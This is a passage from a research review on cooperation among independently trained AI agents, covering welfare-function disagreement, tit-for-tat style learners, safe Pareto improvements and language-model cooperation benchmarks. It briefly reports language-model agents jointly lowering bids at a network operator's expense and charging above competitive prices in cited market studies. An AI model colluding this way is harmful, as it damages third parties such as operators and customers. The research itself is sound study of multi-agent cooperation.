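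The agents played in five text-based worlds. Merchants haggled over prices, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated a defensive alliance, friends chose a pub, and contestants on a reality show played small games such as Chicken. The final evaluation used 14 unseen scenarios with unfamiliar partners, including some of the best entries. The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline.

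The average score was close to 0.9 in one scenario but below half the maximum in most. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The same three agents ranked highest under several methods, so the differences between entries were not just noise.

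Several contestants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. The unseen scenarios changed the time, place, number of players and partners but kept the same five kinds of dilemma, so what worked for some agents in practice did not carry over even to similar scenarios. The low scores are less informative about language models in general, because Gemma 2 sometimes lost track of its goal or produced irrelevant text, and it is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

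### Learning to tell partners apart

An agent that meets strangers in a mixed game should cooperate with those who will cooperate and protect itself from the rest. Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, measured both abilities. Their cooperative score compares an agent's reward among cooperative partners with what it would get if everyone cooperated. Their competitive score compares its reward among uncooperative partners with the best it could achieve against them. An agent's adaptability is the lower of the two:

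S_A = min(S_comp, S_coop).

Taking the minimum of the two scores prevents a high one from offsetting a low one. In the prisoner's dilemma, one group of agents mostly defected, averaging 0.967 on the competitive score and 0.059 on the cooperative one. The mean of these two figures is 0.51, but the agents' adaptability was only 0.057.

Pedersen and Crandall used a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt for three hunters, and a game in which players give tokens to each other or steal them. At each step, the agents chose among ready-made strategies rather than individual actions. Some trained with ordinary exploration, with only an occasional random choice. Others first chose entirely at random and trained a model on the results, then followed that model and trained again on the new results. Both kinds of agent finished learning before the test.

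Average adaptability was 0.188 with ordinary exploration and 0.418 with the two-stage method. In the stag hunt, 41 of the 90 agents trained with ordinary exploration always hunted the hare and the other 49 always hunted the stag, whoever their partners were. This happened because an agent that starts to favour one strategy collects little evidence about when another would be better. Agents that had first tried everything at random, as the two-stage method requires, were more likely to match their strategy to their partners.

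They were still far from reliable. In the stag hunt, their cooperative scores averaged between 0.25 and 0.31, compared with 0.58 to 0.66 for agents trained with ordinary exploration, about half of which hunted the stag unconditionally. The test partners were also easy to classify, since most always cooperated, always acted selfishly or played tit-for-tat. Pedersen and Crandall acknowledge that random exploration may work less well when agents have to discover whole strategies for themselves.

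### Finding the cause of a low score

Suppose two separately trained agents could earn 3 each but earn only 1 each when they meet. They may be following incompatible conventions, as in the lever game, or at least one may be playing badly because the situation is unfamiliar. Both may be defecting. Or each may be willing to cooperate, but only on terms that the other rejects. The score is consistent with all of these explanations, which call for different remedies. More varied training would help an agent that plays badly in unfamiliar situations, but would not by itself give a defector a reason to cooperate.

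Freezing one agent and training a new partner against it can narrow down why the original pair failed to cooperate. If the new pair earns 3 each, the frozen agent was able to cooperate, and the failure came from incompatible conventions, an unfamiliar situation or defection by the other agent. Repeating the test with the other agent frozen helps distinguish these cases. If the new partner learns to defect and both still earn 1, the frozen agent probably defects unconditionally. If the new partner accepts a smaller share, so that the frozen agent earns, say, 4 and the partner 2, the original pair had probably disagreed over terms.

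Melting Pot includes a version of this check, in which a new agent trains directly on a test scenario. In the river-cleaning world and one version of Harvest, some of these agents scored lower than agents that had never seen the scenario, because they pursued their own rewards where cooperation was needed. An agent's failure to find a good reply through training therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

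The sellers that Eschenbaum and colleagues paired after training earned low profits because their strategies were incompatible, not because they had decided to compete. Their profits alone would have been misleading. Disagreement over terms is easiest to recognise in cross-play on bargaining problems, when each agent has already reached agreement with its training partner.

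## Deadlock over which agreement to follow

Two agents that have each learned to cooperate with a training partner can still gain nothing when paired with each other, because they learned different terms. This can happen in any bargaining problem, where the agents rank the possible agreements differently, even if neither agent is greedy or incompetent. For example, two developers may both want a fair outcome but disagree about which outcome is fair, and their agents will then hold out for different agreements. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* by pairing agents from separate training runs.

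### Three fair answers to one game

In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Stastny and colleagues used an asymmetric version, shown here with the Bach fan's payoff first.

| | Stravinsky fan chooses Bach | Stravinsky fan chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bach fan chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

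Going to either concert together is an equilibrium. Neither friend gains from a mismatch, so neither is tempted to defect. They could also choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see, which would give the Bach fan an average payoff of 3 and the Stravinsky fan 1.5.

A developer who wants a fair agent needs a welfare function, a rule that scores joint outcomes. Three common ones disagree about this game:

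| Welfare function | Both Bach | Both Stravinsky | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs (utilitarian) | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Payoff of the worst-off agent (egalitarian) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Product of payoffs (Nash) | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the highest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the worst-off agent the most, and a fair coin toss between them gives the highest product of expected payoffs. The toss is the best possible outcome by the product rule because, if the coin lands on Bach with probability p, the product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The rule strictly multiplies the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement, but they would get 0 here, so their gains equal their payoffs.

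Suppose the Bach fan's developer maximises the sum of the agents' payoffs and the Stravinsky fan's developer maximises the payoff of the worst-off agent. The agents then go to different concerts and get 0 each, which is the worst outcome in the game under both welfare functions.

A symmetric version is easier. If the two concerts had payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss would give each friend 2.5 on average, and none of the three welfare functions would rate anything higher. Welfare functions also rule out some demands in asymmetric games. Stastny and colleagues consider two equilibria with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second agent prefers (1, 11), but swapping the payoffs in the other equilibrium gives (10, 15), which is better for both agents than (1, 11). So no welfare function that treats the agents alike and respects Pareto improvements could choose (1, 11). In the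 asymmetric concert game, this test rules out none of the three answers.

The choice of agreement can also depend on the units of reward. If the Stravinsky fan's developer multiplies all its rewards by four, the payoffs become (4, 4) for Bach and (2, 8) for Stravinsky. Maximising the sum then selects Stravinsky and maximising the worst-off payoff selects Bach, the reverse of before. Maximising the product still selects the coin toss.

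Two developers who both care about equality may still disagree about which outcome is equal. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) points out that comparing raw rewards in an asymmetric dilemma can penalise an agent that is cooperating fully, and proposes judging each agent's reward relative to its own possible range. In the concert game, the ranges are 0 to 4 and 0 to 2. The coin toss gives each agent 75 percent of its maximum, so it is the equal outcome by this measure, whereas Stravinsky is the equal outcome in raw rewards.

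### Cooperate, detect, punish

One of the two learning methods that Stastny and colleagues tested was a version of tit-for-tat for Markov games, where cooperating takes a long series of moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced the original and called it approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Before it meets anyone, an amTFT agent trains two pairs of policies in simulation. The cooperative pair maximises the sum of both agents' rewards, while in the selfish pair each agent maximises its own. When the agent then meets a partner, it follows three steps:

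1. It cooperates, by playing its half of the cooperative pair.
2. It checks each of the partner's moves for signs of defection. It estimates D = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, a₂ᶜ), where a₂ is the partner's actual move, a₂ᶜ is the cooperative move, and Q₂ is the partner's expected total reward if both agents cooperate from then on. It adds these gains to a running balance.
3. If the balance passes a threshold, it punishes by playing the selfish policy for k steps and then returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the partner loses more from the punishment than it gained.

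In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that defects once gains 2 compared with mutual cooperation. It loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make the defection unprofitable, ignoring discounting.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coin Game, where each agent can gain by taking the other's coins. Two amTFT agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 68 for two unconditional cooperators and 2 for two selfish agents. Against a selfish agent, an unconditional cooperator scored 58 points less than another selfish agent would have, while an amTFT agent scored only 16 less.

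The agent judges its partner by the partner's gains rather than its exact moves, so it does not punish a partner for cooperating in an unfamiliar way. But Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that strategies from different cooperative pairs work together, and that all cooperative pairs divide the rewards in the same way. This assumption is false in a bargaining problem. They noted that without it, agents would have to agree on how to split the gains, but they left that problem aside.

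Stastny and colleagues generalised the method so that the cooperative pair can maximise any welfare function. They used the sum of rewards and an inequity-averse version of it, which subtracts a penalty for differences between the agents' recent rewards. In the concert game, the sum leads to Bach and the inequity-averse version leads to Stravinsky. They also made punishment harsher by replacing the selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's reward.

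### Results in self-play and cross-play

The other learning method was LOLA, which shapes its partner's next update and has no explicit welfare function. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the average payoffs per round for both methods in the repeated concert game, with 40 training runs per method.

| Pairing | Bach fan | Stravinsky fan |
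|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, from different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| amTFT, both maximising the sum, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| amTFT, both maximising the sum, from different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| amTFT, both inequity-averse, from different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| amTFT, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LOLA pairs that trained together nearly always settled on Bach, on Stravinsky or on taking turns. Their payoffs imply that they went to the same concert in about 90 percent of rounds. Agents from different runs did so in only about 45 percent, and their payoffs were slightly lower than the 1.5 and 0.75 that two agents choosing at random would average. Chance events in training had led these agents to different agreements, although no developer had given them different ideas of fairness. Each agent then punished departures from its own agreement.

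Agents trained with amTFT in different runs did almost as well as agents trained together if they maximised the same welfare function. If they maximised different ones, they got nothing, regardless of which agent had which function. For example, when the Bach fan's developer cares about inequality and the Stravinsky fan's developer cares about the total payoff, each agent defers to the other's taste, so they still go to different concerts.

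The later paper compared four games. Two were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, where both agents can readily recognise the same outcome as cooperation. The other two were bargaining problems, the concert game and a new "asymmetric bargaining Coin Game". In the new game, two coins appear on a grid at a time. Both agents must step onto a Cooperation coin together to collect it, which always benefits one agent more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. Always collecting Cooperation coins gives the highest total reward, but a developer who dislikes inequality would let the less favoured agent take a Disagreement coin now and then.

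Stastny and colleagues needed a score that did not take sides between the welfare functions. For each one, they measured how far a pair had moved from complete failure (0) to the best possible result (1), and then used whichever figure was higher:

score = max_w [ w(π) − w(failure) ] / [ w(best) − w(failure) ].

A pair scores 1 if its behaviour is ideal by either standard. Agents from separate runs typically still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when these agents used the same welfare function and steeply when they used different ones.

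The next table gives scores for amTFT agents from separate runs of the bargaining Coin Game. "Either" refers to an agent that accepts both welfare functions.

| | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent: either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different welfare functions scored 0.12 with the functions assigned one way and 0.92 with them exchanged. The game's rules could explain the difference if the first agent is the one that benefits more from Cooperation coins. In the pair that scored 0.12, each agent's welfare function favoured itself. The first wanted only Cooperation coins collected, while the second also took Disagreement coins as compensation. With the functions exchanged, the first agent would have let the second take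 extra coins, but the second did not want any. Different welfare functions therefore cause deadlock in this game only when the agents' demands conflict. In the concert game, by contrast, the agents get nothing from any mismatch.

These results show that the failure can happen, but they are a weak guide to how often it would happen. Stastny and colleagues discarded runs of the concert game in which agents trained to maximise the sum learned the egalitarian outcome instead. They also discarded LOLA runs of the bargaining Coin Game in which neither agent learned to collect any coins competently. The remaining LOLA agents in that game mostly learned similar, fairly equal arrangements, so the two groups labelled as having different welfare functions did not differ much. The evidence for severe failure in that game comes mainly from amTFT.

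### Mistaking disagreement for defection

An amTFT agent can only cooperate with its partner or punish it. In the bargaining Coin Game, an inequity-averse agent may take a Disagreement coin as part of an arrangement it has learned to treat as fair. A partner that maximises the sum of both agents' rewards calculates how much more the agent earned than it would have from the cooperative move, and adds the difference to a running total. After enough such moves, the partner punishes the agent. Since neither agent can collect a Cooperation coin alone, either can punish the other by waiting, and a complete breakdown leaves both with nothing.

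In the concert game, the same agents failed without punishing each other. When the Bach fan expects Bach but its partner chooses Stravinsky, the partner gets 0 instead of 1, so the Bach fan estimates its partner's gain as −1. The Stravinsky fan likewise estimates the Bach fan's gain from choosing Bach as −2. Neither detects a profitable defection, so both keep to their own idea of cooperation and get 0 in every round. Making the agents slower to punish might therefore help in the bargaining Coin Game, but it would not help in the concert game.

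### Agents that accept more than one norm

Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. They define a norm as acceptable ways to behave, a rule for detecting violations, and a punishment. Their example, amTFT(W), replaces the single welfare function with a set W of acceptable ones. The agent starts with one function from W. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from W. It punishes only if it detects real defection.

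If two agents in the concert game both accept the same two welfare functions and redraw independently, they have an even chance of agreeing on each redraw and about a 3 percent chance of still disagreeing after five. In the experiments, pairs came close to the Pareto frontier whenever their sets shared at least one welfare function. In the bargaining Coin Game, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the second agent was flexible, and to 0.91 when only the first was.

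A flexible agent does at least as well as an inflexible one against a partner that never changes. But its flexibility also gives the partner's developer a reason not to be flexible, because if an agent accepts both welfare functions and its partner accepts only one, they will end up with the one the partner accepts.

The earlier draft shows this with a version of the concert game in which the agents communicate. Each agent announces which welfare functions it accepts. If the two sets overlap, the agents pick one at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each plays its own favourite. The table includes only agents that accept either only their favourite or both functions.

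| | Stravinsky fan insists | Stravinsky fan is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Bach fan insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Bach fan is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each agent ranks these outcomes in the same order as a driver in Chicken. If both are flexible, either can gain by insisting, and if both insist, they deadlock. An agent does better on average by insisting if the other is more than twice as likely to be flexible as to insist. In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each insists a third of the time and they deadlock in one case out of nine. Randomising agents in the original game would mismatch in five cases out of nine, so the announcements make deadlock much rarer, but each agent still has a reason to insist.

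If the agents had identical preferences, an agent that didn't mind which of two actions they coordinated on could announce both and never do worse for being flexible.

Freezing an agent before release amounts to a commitment. Stastny and colleagues compare it to an example from Thomas Schelling, in which a house buyer's agent can't pay more than $16,000 and can't reach the board that set the limit. If the seller knows this, the buyer wins, unless the seller has already committed to accepting no less than $19,000. Developers who train their agents separately may make such commitments without knowing it.

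### Why robustness and resistance to exploitation conflict

If each agent plays its part of the agreement it prefers, neither can do better than it would under the agreement it likes less. This follows from the definition of an equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by departing alone. The agreement that the Stravinsky fan prefers is an equilibrium, so the Bach fan, who departs from it, gets at most the 2 it would have received under that agreement. By the same reasoning, the Stravinsky fan gets at most 1.

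Stastny and colleagues state this limit for every pairing of two incompatible agreements, but the argument from equilibrium supports it only when each agent follows the agreement that favours itself. In Chicken, for example, if each driver follows the equilibrium that favours the other, both swerve and get 3, more than the 1 that each would get from its worse equilibrium.

When the limit does hold, an agent can beat it only by not playing an equilibrium. For example, a Bach fan that accepts either concert always reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome with a partner that insists on one of them. But a partner that had planned to accept Bach could then get 2 instead of 1 by insisting on Stravinsky. An agent that can agree with many kinds of partner therefore rewards some of them for asking for more, even if the agents can communicate.

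Agents that protect themselves with threats can do much worse than the limit. An agent's minimax payoff is the lowest level to which its partner can hold it when it replies as well as possible. In the concert game, the Stravinsky fan can hold the Bach fan to 2 by always choosing Stravinsky, and the Bach fan can hold the Stravinsky fan to 1 by always choosing Bach. (Randomising would hold them to somewhat less.)

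Stastny and colleagues proved that two agents can both end up at or below their minimax payoffs even when each one's policy is part of an agreement that is optimal by its own welfare function. Each agent follows its agreement until the other first departs from it, then punishes forever. Because the agreements are incompatible, one agent eventually makes a move that the other's agreement does not allow, and the other starts punishing. The punishment holds the first agent to at most its minimax payoff, which is less than its own agreement would give it, so the other agent must also have departed from that agreement. The first agent then punishes too. In the concert game, each agent chooses its own favourite forever and neither makes its best reply, so both get 0 instead of the 2 and 1 they would get by choosing the same concert.

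The proof covers repeated games with a single state, and assumes that the optimal policies are deterministic and that each agent prefers its own agreement to its minimax payoff. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training would usually produce them. An amTFT agent, for instance, returns to cooperation after each punishment. Still, the example shows that a threat meant to protect an agreement can make a disagreement permanent.

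### Assumptions behind the results

The amTFT agents knew each other's rewards in training and play, and had accurate models of the game. Rival developers would often have to rely on each other's reports, which creates an incentive to lie. If two developers agreed to maximise the sum of rewards, the Stravinsky fan's developer could get the Stravinsky concert by claiming that its agent's rewards were four times as large. That lie would not work under the product rule, but the rule depends on what each agent would get without an agreement, which a developer could also misreport.

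All the experiments used two agents. With more agents, flexibility about norms may not be enough to prevent deadlock. For example, if one agent accepts only norms A and B, another only B and C, and a third only A and C, each pair shares a norm but there is none that all three accept.

The experimenters also chose the two welfare functions by hand and wrote the rule for switching between them. In the draft, they say they picked these two largely because standard reinforcement learning could maximise them. A real agent may have no explicit welfare function, and its partner would then have to infer from a few moves whether it was following an unfamiliar norm or defecting. Agents can also disagree about facts, such as what an action will do, and adding welfare functions to the set would not resolve that. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, lists both incompatible beliefs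 and different notions of fairness as obstacles to cooperation.

Researchers later tried having agents learn the welfare function from experience. In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) let a shaping agent choose among three objectives: maximizing its own reward, maximizing the lower of the two agents' rewards, and minimizing the gap between the two rewards. The agent tried these over many episodes and kept the ones that raised its own reward. In Chicken, it learned to be selfish against a naive learner. When two such agents played each other, they learned to use the other two objectives and avoided the crashes that selfish shapers suffer.

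Giving up selfishness can therefore be in an agent's own interest. In the Tandem Game, an agent did better with either alternative than by maximising its own reward, whichever objective its partner used. But Levi and colleagues found no welfare function that worked in every game. For instance, protecting the worst-off agent doesn't settle which concert to choose in the symmetric concert game, because the worst-off agent gets the same payoff at both. Their agents also learned over many episodes with the same partner, so the results don't show how agents that have stopped learning would do with new partners.

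*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests agents with unfamiliar partners in a repeated version of the concert game. Some partners stubbornly choose one composer, some imperfectly copy the agent, and others take turns. A good agent should give way to a partner that insists on its own favourite, keep to its own preference with a copier, and alternate with a turn-taker. These tests measure flexibility well but are less useful for measuring what an agent loses by being flexible, because a stubborn bot insists whether or not the agent would give way, while a rival developer might build a stubborn agent only after learning that others yield.

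### Focal points and agreements between developers

Developers could avoid this deadlock by agreeing on a welfare function before training. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché designed agents that each learn a policy to maximise the shared welfare function. Each agent uses a statistical test to judge whether its partner is learning to do the same, and punishes the partner if it judges otherwise. Two such agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game. The method requires developers to agree on a class of learning algorithms as well as a welfare function. An agent that follows a different fair principle could fail the test, as a selfish one would.

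Without an explicit agreement, developers might still converge on a focal point, an outcome that stands out to everyone. Symmetric games usually have one, such as an equal split. In the asymmetric concert game, (2, 2) stands out because it is equal, (4, 1) because it has the highest total, and the coin toss because it is an obvious compromise. An agent trained to look for a focal point would still need to know which of these stands out most to its partner.

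### Why an agent may refuse a coin toss

Each fan prefers the coin toss to the agreement it likes less, but an agent deciding whether to accept the toss will compare it with what it expects to get otherwise. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that two players in Chicken may each expect the other to swerve, in which case neither will see a coin toss as an improvement.

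In the concert game, a Bach fan that insists on Bach gets 4 if the Stravinsky fan yields and 0 otherwise, so it will refuse a coin toss worth 3 if it thinks the other is more than 75 percent likely to yield. The Stravinsky fan has the same threshold because it gets 2 if it insists and the other yields, and the toss is worth 1.5 to it. They can't both be right to be so confident, but separately trained agents have had no chance to correct each other's expectations. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its confidence during negotiations.

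Taking turns gives the same average payoff as a coin toss and needs no shared source of randomness. Some LOLA pairs learned to take turns during training. Agents that have not trained together would also have to agree on whose preferred concert comes first, since two agents that alternate out of step go to different concerts every time.

### Making failure less costly

Agents may be able to make a standoff less harmful without deciding who should give way. A safe Pareto improvement replaces the original game with one that has the same strategic structure but better payoffs. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two drivers play Chicken, and the second driver also has a "Concede" action that gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. The second driver would never choose this action voluntarily, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff. But the drivers can agree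 in advance to play a symbolic game and then carry out the action and payment assigned to its result.

| Result | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver dares and the second swerves in the symbolic game, the second concedes in the real one and receives 3 from the first, which leaves them with 5 and 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each driver has the same incentives as before and should make the same choices. Neither driver loses by the agreement, whatever those choices are, so they can accept it without agreeing on what would have happened otherwise. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to someone who must choose which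 game others will play.

The method requires binding commitments and helps more in some games than in others. In the asymmetric concert game, both agreements are already Pareto-optimal, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results imply that no safe improvement of this kind exists unless the agents can make payments. Payments between the two agents could change the outcomes (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0) to (4, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 0), but no such scheme can raise the Stravinsky fan's payoff from a deadlock above 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider contracts with outside parties, which make safe improvements possible in nearly every game that is not constant-sum.

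Baumann suggests settling for partial cooperation when full cooperation is too hard. An agent would maximise its own reward plus α times its partner's, setting α to match its estimate of how much weight the partner gives to the agent's reward. Baumann did not test this experimentally, and the formulation assumes the agents already agree on a welfare function.

The concert game shows why that assumption matters. The Bach fan prefers Bach whatever weight α, from 0 to 1, it puts on the other's reward, because 4 + α is always greater than 2 + 2α. The Stravinsky fan therefore can't infer from that choice how cooperative the Bach fan is. The Stravinsky fan prefers Bach only if its own α is above one half. If it starts lower, both agents insist on their favorite, and neither sees any evidence of cooperativeness that it could match. Partial cooperation is more promising when agents can make small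 concessions, such as overlooking an occasional Disagreement coin.

### Negotiation before play

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) consider agents that can read each other's code. In their Scheduling Game, two assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. There is no meeting if the assistants choose different slots, so both users get 0 if each assistant insists on its own user's favourite.

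DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program add a negotiating stage. The programs first work out what would happen if both followed their default plans. If the result would be inefficient, each names a set of better outcomes that it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs follow their default plans.

A program could lose by adding outcomes that favour its partner, because the partner might then insist on them. But each program can safely add outcomes that give the partner no more than the larger of what the partner would have got anyway and the partner's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. The partner has nothing to gain by insisting on these. When both programs add them, each user is guaranteed at least its lowest efficient payoff. In the Scheduling Game this payoff is 1 for each user, so both do at least as well as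 if they met in the third slot.

In the asymmetric concert game, the guarantee would be 2 for the Bach fan and 1 for the Stravinsky fan. The agents could achieve this on average by using a shared random signal to choose Bach a third of the time, Stravinsky a third of the time and different concerts otherwise. These payoffs are much better than 0 each, but lower than the coin toss would give them. They are also the most each agent can get when it plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers and its partner does the same.

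The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each program must be able to read the other's code and recognise that it negotiates compatibly. The users must believe that nobody will punish a program for being willing to negotiate or for adding the safe outcomes. They also need a shared selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agreeing on one is a pure coordination problem, since neither user has to lose by adopting the other's rule.

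Even under these assumptions, negotiation does not settle who gets the rest of the gains. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that in mixed games there are always beliefs under which the users get no more than the guarantee, even if their programs negotiate repeatedly. Each user may keep asking for more because they are confident enough that the other will give way.

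## Language-model agents with conflicting goals

The learners in the earlier sections began with arbitrary estimates or random policies. A language model is first trained on human text, which is full of advice about trust, fairness and revenge. In post-training, its developer then trains it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Either stage could give it tendencies that help it cooperate with an unfamiliar partner.

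How far those habits persist depends on whether the models are trained further after release. Without further training, models cooperate in some situations and defect in others, and their choices depend heavily on how the situation is worded. Models that are trained further with reinforcement learning in a game, each on its own reward, have mostly ended up as greedy as small networks do.

### A single meeting

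In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a two-by-two game. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. The stories describe the consequences in words, without a payoff table. A single model answered for both sides, and a pair of answers counted as a success if it gave the highest total payoff.

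Fifteen models, the newest from late 2025, succeeded in 61 percent of cases on average. Both sides cooperated in 77 percent of the Chicken stories but in only 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Rates of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, although both models came out in November 2025.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less cooperation in *CoopEval*, where they showed models the payoffs and instructed each to maximise its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, defected almost every time in four single-round dilemmas. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas.

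The presentation of the games explains much more of the difference than the choice of models does. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, GPT-5.2 cooperated with itself 59 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 75 percent. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, mutual defection rose to about 91 percent. Just adding the payoffs to the stories lowered the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over 14 models.

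The stories also involve patients, voters and civilians whose interests are missing from the two players' payoffs. A model that accepts limits on weapons may be protecting civilians rather than cooperating with the rival state, so the 47 percent figure is a poor measure of how models treat a partner. In Chicken, the payoffs also encourage caution, because a model that puts avoiding the crash first will swerve regardless of its attitude to the other driver.

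A tendency to cooperate also brings a model less benefit when it plays with other models than when it plays with itself. No model had information about which model it was facing, so Cobben and colleagues could combine answers from different models afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation 44 percentage points less often with the other models than with itself.

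### Repeated games and markets

Agents that expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate, but in some experiments the prompt did much of the work. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had separate copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a network's capacity. An agent's share of the capacity equals its share of the total bids, and it pays whatever it bid. If two agents each value the whole capacity at 2 and bid x and y, the first earns

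2x/(x + y) − x.

In the Nash equilibrium, both agents bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the capacity but earns 0.9. But an agent whose partner bids 0.1 does best by outbidding it with about 0.35, which earns about 1.21.

Yao and colleagues tried several prompts. Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round converged to the equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds recognised that the game was repeated but changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their random opening moves. The agents reached the best joint outcome when they were told how lower bids would help everyone and advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. This advice is close to tit-for-tat, so the experiment shows that Gemini Pro can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it would have found one without help.

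Lowering both bids from 0.5 to 0.1 benefits the bidders at the expense of the network operator, whose revenue falls from 1 to 0.2. The operator would call this collusion. Yao and colleagues also cite market studies in which language-model agents charged more than the competitive price.

To describe the agents' behaviour, they fitted a model in which each agent cares about its own profit plus θ times its estimate of the others' profits, minus a penalty for acting differently from them. When agents can see each other's actions, the weight changes from round to round as

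θ = (τ/T) e^(−λE),

where τ is the number of rounds left out of T, E is how far the others have exceeded the cooperative level, and λ is a constant. Halfway through the game, θ is at most one half, and a large deviation by the others sends it close to zero. Yao and colleagues derived this rule partly from the reasoning that the agents wrote out, which may differ from whatever actually produced their bids. With more than two agents, cooperation also depended on seeing individual bids. Agents that saw only the total did not get near the best joint outcome.

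### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

CoopEval tests the effect of repetition more cleanly, because the same six models played the same dilemmas with and without it, always under instructions to maximise their own points. Models from different developers played each other, so the results apply to independently trained agents. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number in points, but the player who named it gains 2 more and the other loses 2.

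Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that everyone defecting scores 0 and everyone cooperating scores 1. They also simulated users gradually switching to whichever models earned more. The last column gives the average score after 1,000 steps of this simulation.

| Arrangement | What it needs from outside the agents | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
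| Repetition | The same partner again, a record of past moves and no known last round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | Lasting identities and a reliable public record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation (fuller record) | The same, plus the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | A trusted third party that acts for the agents according to a public plan | 0.70 | 1.00 |
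| Contract | Enforcement, and payments that both sides value | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the repeated games, another round followed with probability 0.8, and agents saw the last three rounds. This probability was well above the 0.5 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation as an equilibrium in this prisoner's dilemma, which had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Cooperation fell sharply when agents met a new partner each round, even though they could see the partner's record. The drop was partly due to how the models used that record. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. A fuller record lowered the score further, although it should have helped agents tell a selfish defection from a justified punishment.

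A mediator can solve the prisoner's dilemma by announcing that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player that delegates alone. If the other player delegates, a player earns 2 by also delegating but only 1 by refusing and defecting, because the mediator then defects for the other player. Delegating is never worse than choosing for oneself, whatever the other player does.

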